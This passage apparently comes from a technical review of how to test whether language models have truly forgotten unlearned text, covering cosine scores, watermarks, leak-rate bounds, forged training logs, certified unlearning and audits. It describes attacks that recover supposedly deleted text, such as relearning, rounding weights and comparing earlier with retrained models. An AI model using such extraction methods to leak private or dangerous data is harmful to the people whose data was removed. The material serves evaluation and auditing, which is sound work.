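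The watermark can't help with a book that is already in a model's training data unless the owner marked it beforehand. A watermark score of zero has much the same weakness as a cosine of zero, since a model that refuses to answer, or gives a fact in its own words, may produce no pattern while still retaining the text. The AUCs in the table come from retrained models, which never saw the forget set, so they don't show how often this would happen after suppression. When Lu and colleagues compared unlearning methods, two removed the forget set's watermark well but also removed much of the retain set's, which is consistent with general damage to the model.

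### Text that follows from a book without resembling it

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, examine the opposite case, in which what the model retains doesn't resemble the forget set. They trained Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and related fan fiction, then used NPO to make it forget one novel, which was published too late to be in the model's original training data. They applied the membership test Min-K% to sentences from that novel's fan fiction. The further a sentence's embedding was from the novel's embeddings, the more likely the test was to class the sentence as not unlearned.

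They conclude that the test misses knowledge derived from the novel. But there is a simpler explanation: the original model had apparently trained on the fan fiction itself, which the unlearning request did not include. A membership test that still detected those sentences would therefore be correct.

Their main experiment doesn't depend on fan fiction. They wrote an algorithm that builds a surrogate set of sentences for any forget set:

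1. Fine-tune the original model on the forget set again, and keep both versions.
2. Start from a sentence in the forget set and search for changes that move its embedding away from the rest of the set.
3. Have the model rephrase the result, favouring words that the fine-tuned version finds more likely, and repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Keep the sentence only if it is fluent, far from its 100 nearest neighbours in the forget set, and clearly more probable after the fine-tuning than before.

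The last condition is meant to ensure that the sentence derives from the forget set, because learning the forget set makes the sentence more likely. A hundred such sentences can be enough for a test.

Jia and colleagues applied this to Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B-beta, with three forget sets: the novel, a collection of toxic comments and a dataset on biological weapons. They unlearned each set from each model, once with NPO and once with RMU, which made 18 unlearned models. They scored these with seven measures, none of which was the cosine similarity between an output and a reference. The measures included the probability of the text, a search for prompts that would elicit it, predictions read from the hidden layers and membership inference. Another measure estimated how unlearning had changed the weights and reversed the change.

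In 61.1% of cases, a measure's average scores for the forget set and its surrogate were more than half a standard deviation apart, and usually the surrogate looked less thoroughly unlearned. Half a standard deviation is a modest gap, equivalent to an AUC of 0.64 if both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

It is also debatable whether the surrogate sentences should disappear. Training on a fantasy novel makes many sentences about swords and prophecies more probable, and a model retrained on the other 11 novels would also give them high probability. Jia and colleagues didn't compare with such a model because they were testing whether knowledge derived from the forget set had gone, a stricter aim than matching a retrained model. Their results therefore show that seven measures can miss related material, but they don't show that this material is residual memorisation.

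A cosine score would be especially easy to distort in this way, because it measures closeness to a reference text and the algorithm selects sentences that are far from the forget set. If an unlearned model produced one of these sentences, its cosine similarity with the forgotten text would probably be low, however much of the sentence derived from that text. The size of the effect is uncertain because the embeddings in the experiment come from the language model itself rather than from a sentence encoder.

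### Where a cosine score is good enough

Cosine similarity is adequate for tracking changes in one model's answers if the questions, references and encoder stay the same. A developer can use it to see whether further training is bringing old answers back, or whether unlearning is worsening answers about the retain set. It can also sort thousands of answers with little computation, so that a person can read the most similar ones first. In these uses, a high score is a reason to look more closely, but a low score doesn't establish whether the model has forgotten the text.

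Cosine similarity is not adequate for deciding that a model has forgotten a text, or for choosing an unlearning method by its low score. It also cannot show whether an answer comes from the forget set or from a similar text that the model is allowed to keep. Extraction strength or exact memorisation is a better starting point for deciding whether a text has been forgotten, if the evaluator has the text and access to the model's token predictions.

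Anyone who still wants to use a cosine threshold as a pass mark should first measure its AUC on unlearned models. Models that recite the text again after their weights are rounded would make a good test group, because they must have retained the text all along. Retrained models could be the controls.

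## Can any measurement certify that a text has been forgotten?

A company that reports successful unlearning may mean that the model did not produce the text in the company's tests, that nobody can practically extract the text, or that the model is equivalent to one that never trained on it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
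| The model did not produce the text in these tests | The prompts, sampling settings and outputs | A leak in the outputs that the evaluator missed |
| Nobody can practically extract the text | Failed attempts by capable attackers with stated access and resources | One successful extraction within those limits |
| The model is equivalent to a retrained one | A proof about the unlearning procedure, and evidence that the company followed it | A test that reliably tells unlearned models from retrained ones |

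Equivalence to retraining doesn't guarantee the other two claims. A model retrained without a news article can still recite a sentence from it if a website in the retain set quoted that sentence. A test that finds no trace of a text also doesn't rule out extraction, since some models recited texts again after relearning.

### What 400 clean answers show

Suppose an evaluator draws 400 independent prompts at random from some large collection and finds no leak. If the model leaks on a share p of such prompts, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when

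p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.0075

The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is at most about 0.75%. For n clean prompts, this upper bound is approximately 3/n.

| Independent prompts without a leak | Upper bound on the leak rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

A rate of 0.75% may be too high for a busy service, since a million similar prompts would then produce about 7,500 leaks.

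The prompts also have to be independent. TOFU's largest forget set has 400 questions about only 20 authors. If a model that leaks one fact about an author tends to leak the others too, the test is closer to 20 observations than to 400, and the bound rises towards 14%.

The bound on the leak rate covers only prompts from the same collection as the test prompts. Finding no leaks on English questions doesn't limit the leak rate in Hindi. An attacker will also look for the prompt most likely to leak the text, rather than a typical one. Sampling 400 answers to one question gives a bound for that question alone.

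The evaluator must also recognise leaks. If a cosine threshold catches only half of them, the bound on the true leak rate doubles to 1.5%.

### Extraction depends on the attacker

A company's claim that nobody can extract a text from its model means little unless the company states what access the attacker has and how many attempts they get. Someone who can read the model's token probabilities or retrain its weights has more ways to extract the text than someone who can only chat with it.

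Failed attacks are more convincing evidence of forgetting if the attackers are independent of the company and know which unlearning method it used. The attackers should also show that the same attacks work on a comparable model that does hold the text. Otherwise, the failure may only mean that the attacks were poor. Even if all these conditions are met, the claim that the model has forgotten the text is provisional, because someone may invent a better attack.

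An attacker may have an earlier version of the model as well as the current one. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) retrained models without the text to be forgotten and found that an attacker with both the earlier and retrained models could extract more of that text than one with the earlier model alone. In a test on MUSE with the small model Phi-1.5, an attacker who knew the first half of each deleted passage completed 0.4% of the passages exactly with the retrained model alone, 10.1% with the earlier model alone, and 22.4% with both.

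The earlier model still held the text, and the difference between the two models gave a clue to what the company had deleted, so retraining may have removed the text from the new model. But a claim about extraction should account for earlier versions that the public can download, and any outputs people have saved from them.

### Why the weights cannot prove unlearning

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an evaluator can't establish equivalence by comparing the unlearned model's weights with those of a retrained model, because the same weights could arise with or without the deleted data.

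The argument starts from how models learn. At each training step, the program averages the gradients from a batch of examples and uses that average to update the weights. Different batches can have the same average. Suppose a model has one weight, and a batch contains two examples with gradients of 2 and 4. Two other examples with gradients of 1 and 5 would also give an average of 3, so they would produce the same update.

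A dishonest company could fake a deletion by altering its training log. Suppose the log records every batch and the weights after every step. A verifier checks it by recomputing steps, and accepts small differences because computers don't all round numbers in the same way. The company finds each step that used the text and replaces the batch in the log with one that lacks the text but has nearly the same effect on the weights. The log now describes a training run without the text, although the company has not changed the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

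They prove that forging becomes easier as batches grow. Let σ² be the variance of a single example's update, summed over all the weights, and b the batch size. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean,

Pr[a batch's update is at least ε from the mean update] ≤ σ² / (b·ε²)

If two batches are both within ε of the mean, they are within 2ε of each other. When σ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, two random batches of 1,000 examples are both within ε of the mean at least 81% of the time. For two batches of 10,000, this rises to at least 98%.

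Thudi and colleagues also forged training steps for a small classifier of handwritten digits. They drew many random batches that left out the deleted image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the recomputed weights were only about 0.000001 away from the logged ones.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure used to remove a text's influence. A company can claim to have run such a procedure, and an outside auditor can check that it did. Examining the finished weights cannot replace that check.

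The theorem is most persuasive when one example has little effect on each training step, and less persuasive when a model has memorised a text word for word. If a model confidently completes a random 12-digit account number, it is hard to imagine a natural batch of other texts that would have taught it the same digits. So inspecting a model can give strong evidence that unlearning failed, but it can't prove that unlearning succeeded, because a model with unremarkable weights and outputs may or may not have been trained on the text.

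### Can a verifier catch a forged log?

A difference of 0.000001 is small only if honest recomputation produces errors of a similar size. Such errors arise because computers may add the same numbers in a different order. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured them in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* for several types of neural network trained on tables, images and text. Existing forging methods produced errors that were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who set the tolerance at the size of the recomputation errors would reject the forgeries.

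In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) calculate how rare suitable replacement data would be. Under their assumptions, the volume of data points whose gradients come within ε of a target shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the data's dimension and r is the number of directions in which changing the data hardly affects the gradient. With d = 10, r = 2 and ε = 0.01, this factor is 10⁻⁸. A forger would therefore have to use very unusual data, which a statistical test might detect.

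Someone could still search deliberately for these rare cases, though, and Dixit and colleagues say only that detection is possible in principle. Their calculation also treats data as points in a continuous space, which fits images better than text.

These two studies weaken the case against using training logs as evidence, but they don't show that the finished model can serve as evidence, because the verifier still catches the forger by checking the training process. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes checking that process with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it carried out a computation without revealing the data. The framework includes defences against two known forging methods. Even a perfect proof would apply only to the data that the company declared, so a copy of the text under another name could still be in the retain set.

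### What certified procedures offer

Some procedures are mathematically proven to match the results of retraining, exactly or approximately. One is SISA, which splits the data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions. With 20 equal shards, a company can delete one text by retraining one model on a twentieth of the data.

This saving shrinks as requests accumulate. Twenty requests spread at random would affect 64% of the shards on average. Sharding also works poorly for large language models, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data and the company has to run all 20 to answer a prompt.

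For very simple models, arithmetic can replace retraining. Suppose a model predicts the average of its training values. If those values are 2, 4 and 9, it predicts 5. Deleting the 9 changes the prediction to (3 · 5 − 9)/2 = 3, which is exactly what retraining on 2 and 4 would give.

Most models have no such formula. But if the loss is convex, meaning that it has the shape of a bowl with no separate valleys, it is often possible to limit how far a deletion can move the best weights. A certified method can then approximate the retrained weights and add enough random noise to hide the remaining error. If the error is at most Δ, a standard result from differential privacy shows that Gaussian noise with standard deviation

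σ = Δ · √(2 · ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

in every weight gives (ε, δ)-indistinguishability from a retrained model with the same noise, for ε below 1. If Δ is 0.01, ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.00001, σ is about 0.097. In a model with 7 billion weights, the noise would then move the weights a total distance of about 8,100 to hide an error of 0.01. That much noise would probably ruin a language model.

Finding Δ is the harder problem because a neural network's loss has many minima, and retraining without a text may end in a different one. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) reports that most certified methods require a convex loss or a unique best solution. Only a few recent methods have guarantees for non-convex losses.

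Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested two certified unlearning methods on a small image classifier with about 55% accuracy. One, model clipping, keeps the weights within a fixed distance of zero while adding noise at many steps, then trains on the retain set. The other, rewind-to-delete, adds noise once at the end. Its proof assumes that every training step uses the whole dataset, which is impractical for a large language model. They also ran experiments on a small network trained on Shakespeare, but only with uncertified methods. Certified unlearning of a large language model would go far beyond any of these tests.

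### An audit that can refute a claim

Sarmasarkar and colleagues use membership inference to test a claimed value of ε:

1. Divide the candidate forget data into batches and choose half of them at random.
2. Train a model on the retain set and the chosen batches, then unlearn those batches.
3. Guess from the unlearned model which batches it had trained on, and skip the doubtful ones.
4. Repeat with new random choices, and calculate how large ε must be to explain the number of correct guesses.

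If unlearning worked perfectly, the guesses would be right half the time. When one of two batches is chosen, ε-unlearning (with δ = 0) limits the success rate to e^(2ε)/(1 + e^(2ε)). A true success rate of 90% therefore means that ε is at least 1.1, and a rate of 99% means it is at least 2.3. Guessing thousands of batches at once can show that ε is much larger.

The table gives the lower bounds at 95% confidence. For the images, the forget set was a random sample of the training data.

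| Method | Images | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Correction using the loss's curvature | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Training on the retain set alone | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then retain training | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Model clipping | about 0 | not tested |

An ε of 80 provides no useful protection, so the audit refutes any claim that the first three methods closely match retraining on the images. The curvature method does have a proof, but the proof assumes a convex loss, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues deliberately ran the method on a network whose loss isn't convex. A certificate's assumptions are therefore worth checking as well as its ε.

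A low bound doesn't confirm that unlearning worked. The audit gave model clipping a bound of about 0 even when its guaranteed ε was 100,000, a value that permits almost any difference from retraining. The method may perform far better than its guarantee, or the audit may be too weak to detect the difference. The bound also depends on the data, so an auditor who tested gradient ascent only on Shakespeare would have seen a bound of 0.17 and missed the problem on images.

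The amount of computation required is another obstacle. For the uncertified methods, the audit used 50 rounds of training and unlearning to calibrate the guesses and another 10 to test them. Doing this with a large language model trained from scratch would take far more computation than the single retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. A company could audit a fine-tuning stage or a smaller model, but would then have to assume that the result carries over.

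*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that definitions of unlearning based on a retrained model generally can't be audited. It replaces the comparison with a condition of statistical independence that evaluators can test on a model's outputs. If the model's loss of usefulness is also limited, this condition implies approximate unlearning. Evaluators would still have to test the condition on a finite sample, so the result would have the same kind of uncertainty as in the 400-prompt example.

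### Methods that use only the forget set

Gradient ascent and NPO are attractive because they don't need the retain set. But an impossibility theorem by Yu and colleagues, which concerns models that learned the same data in different orders, suggests that methods that don't use the retain set can't guarantee equivalence in general.

As described earlier, gradient ascent drives two such linear-regression models further apart with each step. The proof also assumes that each training stage included a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. Yu and colleagues measure the gap by the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions on test data, and prove that after enough steps it is at least

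c · (1 + ρ)^(2t)

where t is the number of steps and c and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data. If both models were within a tolerance ε of the same retrained model, they could differ from each other by at most 4ε. Once the lower bound passes 4ε, at least one of them must have missed the target.

Gradient ascent still fails in the long run even if the two training orders have different retrained models as their targets, because those targets stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep diverging. A better objection to this argument is that gradient ascent ruins almost any model if it runs for long enough, whatever the training order. The theorem does not settle whether both models could match retraining after a few steps.

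The experiments on language models address this gap. Besides the differences in forgetting speed described earlier, Yu and colleagues found that the effect of unlearning on school mathematics accuracy could vary by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of training.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether unlearning one wording would remove another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three answers to each of 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two compliant answers in different words. They used six training orders, then applied the same algorithm, gradient ascent, to unlearn one of the compliant answers. In two of the six cases, both compliant answers became less probable than the refusal. In the other four, only the targeted wording did.

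The result doesn't apply to methods that use the retain set, prepare for deletion during training or have certificates based on stronger assumptions. Yu and colleagues describe the choice as a triangle, in which no method can do all three of ignoring the training history, using only gradients from the forget set and guaranteeing equivalence to retraining.

### Is retraining the right standard?

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for making a model equivalent to one retrained with a precisely defined forget set left out. They point out that many other requests have no such baseline. "Forget Stephen King", for example, could refer to his biography, quotations from his novels or discussions of their film adaptations. Someone has to decide what the model may say, which is a question of policy rather than data deletion.

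They class cosine similarity to the true answer and ROUGE as measures of "output failure", which can't establish unlearning without a retrained model for comparison. They also criticise later papers, including the one by Yuan and colleagues, for using TOFU without the retrained model that the benchmark provides.

Yuan and colleagues had argued two years earlier that this reference is a poor target, because its answers are unpredictable and often false. People who asked for deletion might have to publish the truth about themselves to correct a false answer. They also couldn't tell whether a partly correct answer came from failed unlearning or an ordinary mistake. Yuan and colleagues prefer targets a developer can specify in advance, such as a refusal or maximum uncertainty about the next word.

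The two positions are compatible, because a retrained model can be a valid standard for testing without being a good product. A developer could first remove the text's influence and then train the model to decline questions about the person. Skipping the first step would be riskier, especially if the developer later released the weights.

Equivalence to retraining is also not always a strict enough standard. If the aim is to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon, a model retrained without the text could still work out the same instructions from other texts. The test must therefore measure what the model can do, whatever its training data.

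In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, set a standard for when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The likelihood of extracting that data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, even unintentionally. Assessors must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

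This standard is closer to the claim that nobody can practically extract the text than to the claim that the model is equivalent to one retrained without it. A model retrained without one person's records could still contain another person's, so it might fail the test. A low average cosine score would be weak evidence under this standard, because it could hide a leak about one person and wouldn't measure whether data can be extracted directly from the weights. The test concerns all the personal data in a model and doesn't settle whether unlearning satisfies a single person's request for deletion.

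### What an evaluation report should state

A useful report includes enough detail for readers to see which claim the evidence supports. The invented example below concerns a model that was supposed to forget 400 answers about 20 people.

| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Someone who can only chat with the model cannot obtain the forgotten answers |
| Procedure and history | NPO with retain training; an earlier version of the model is public |
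| Cosine variant | Output against true answer, with the encoder named and negative values set to zero; mean 0.06, or 0.03 with shuffled references |
| Retrained range | Mean cosine of 0.04 to 0.07 over five retrained models |
| Worst cases | Three answers above 0.9, all about the same person; no retrained model has an answer above 0.4 |
| Sampling | 200 answers per question at temperature 1; correct answers to 9 questions, against at most 2 for any retrained model |
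| Probability tests | Extraction strength of 0.15, against 0.05 to 0.07 for the retrained models |
| Recovery tests | Correct answers to 31 questions after rounding to four bits, and to 60 after relearning without the answers; at most 2 and 12 for the retrained models |

The claim is false even though the mean cosine is within the range for retrained models. The model gives three answers about one person almost word for word in an ordinary chat, and repeated sampling reveals answers to several more questions. The recovery tests don't apply to someone who can only chat with the model, but they give the company a strong reason not to release the weights.

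If the evaluator finds no leaks, the report should give the upper bound on the leak rate and explain how the prompts were chosen. If there is no retrained model, the report should say so and name any substitute, such as the model's scores on comparable facts it never encountered. The reader also needs the scores on the retain set to judge whether the unlearned model forgot the answers or just stopped working.
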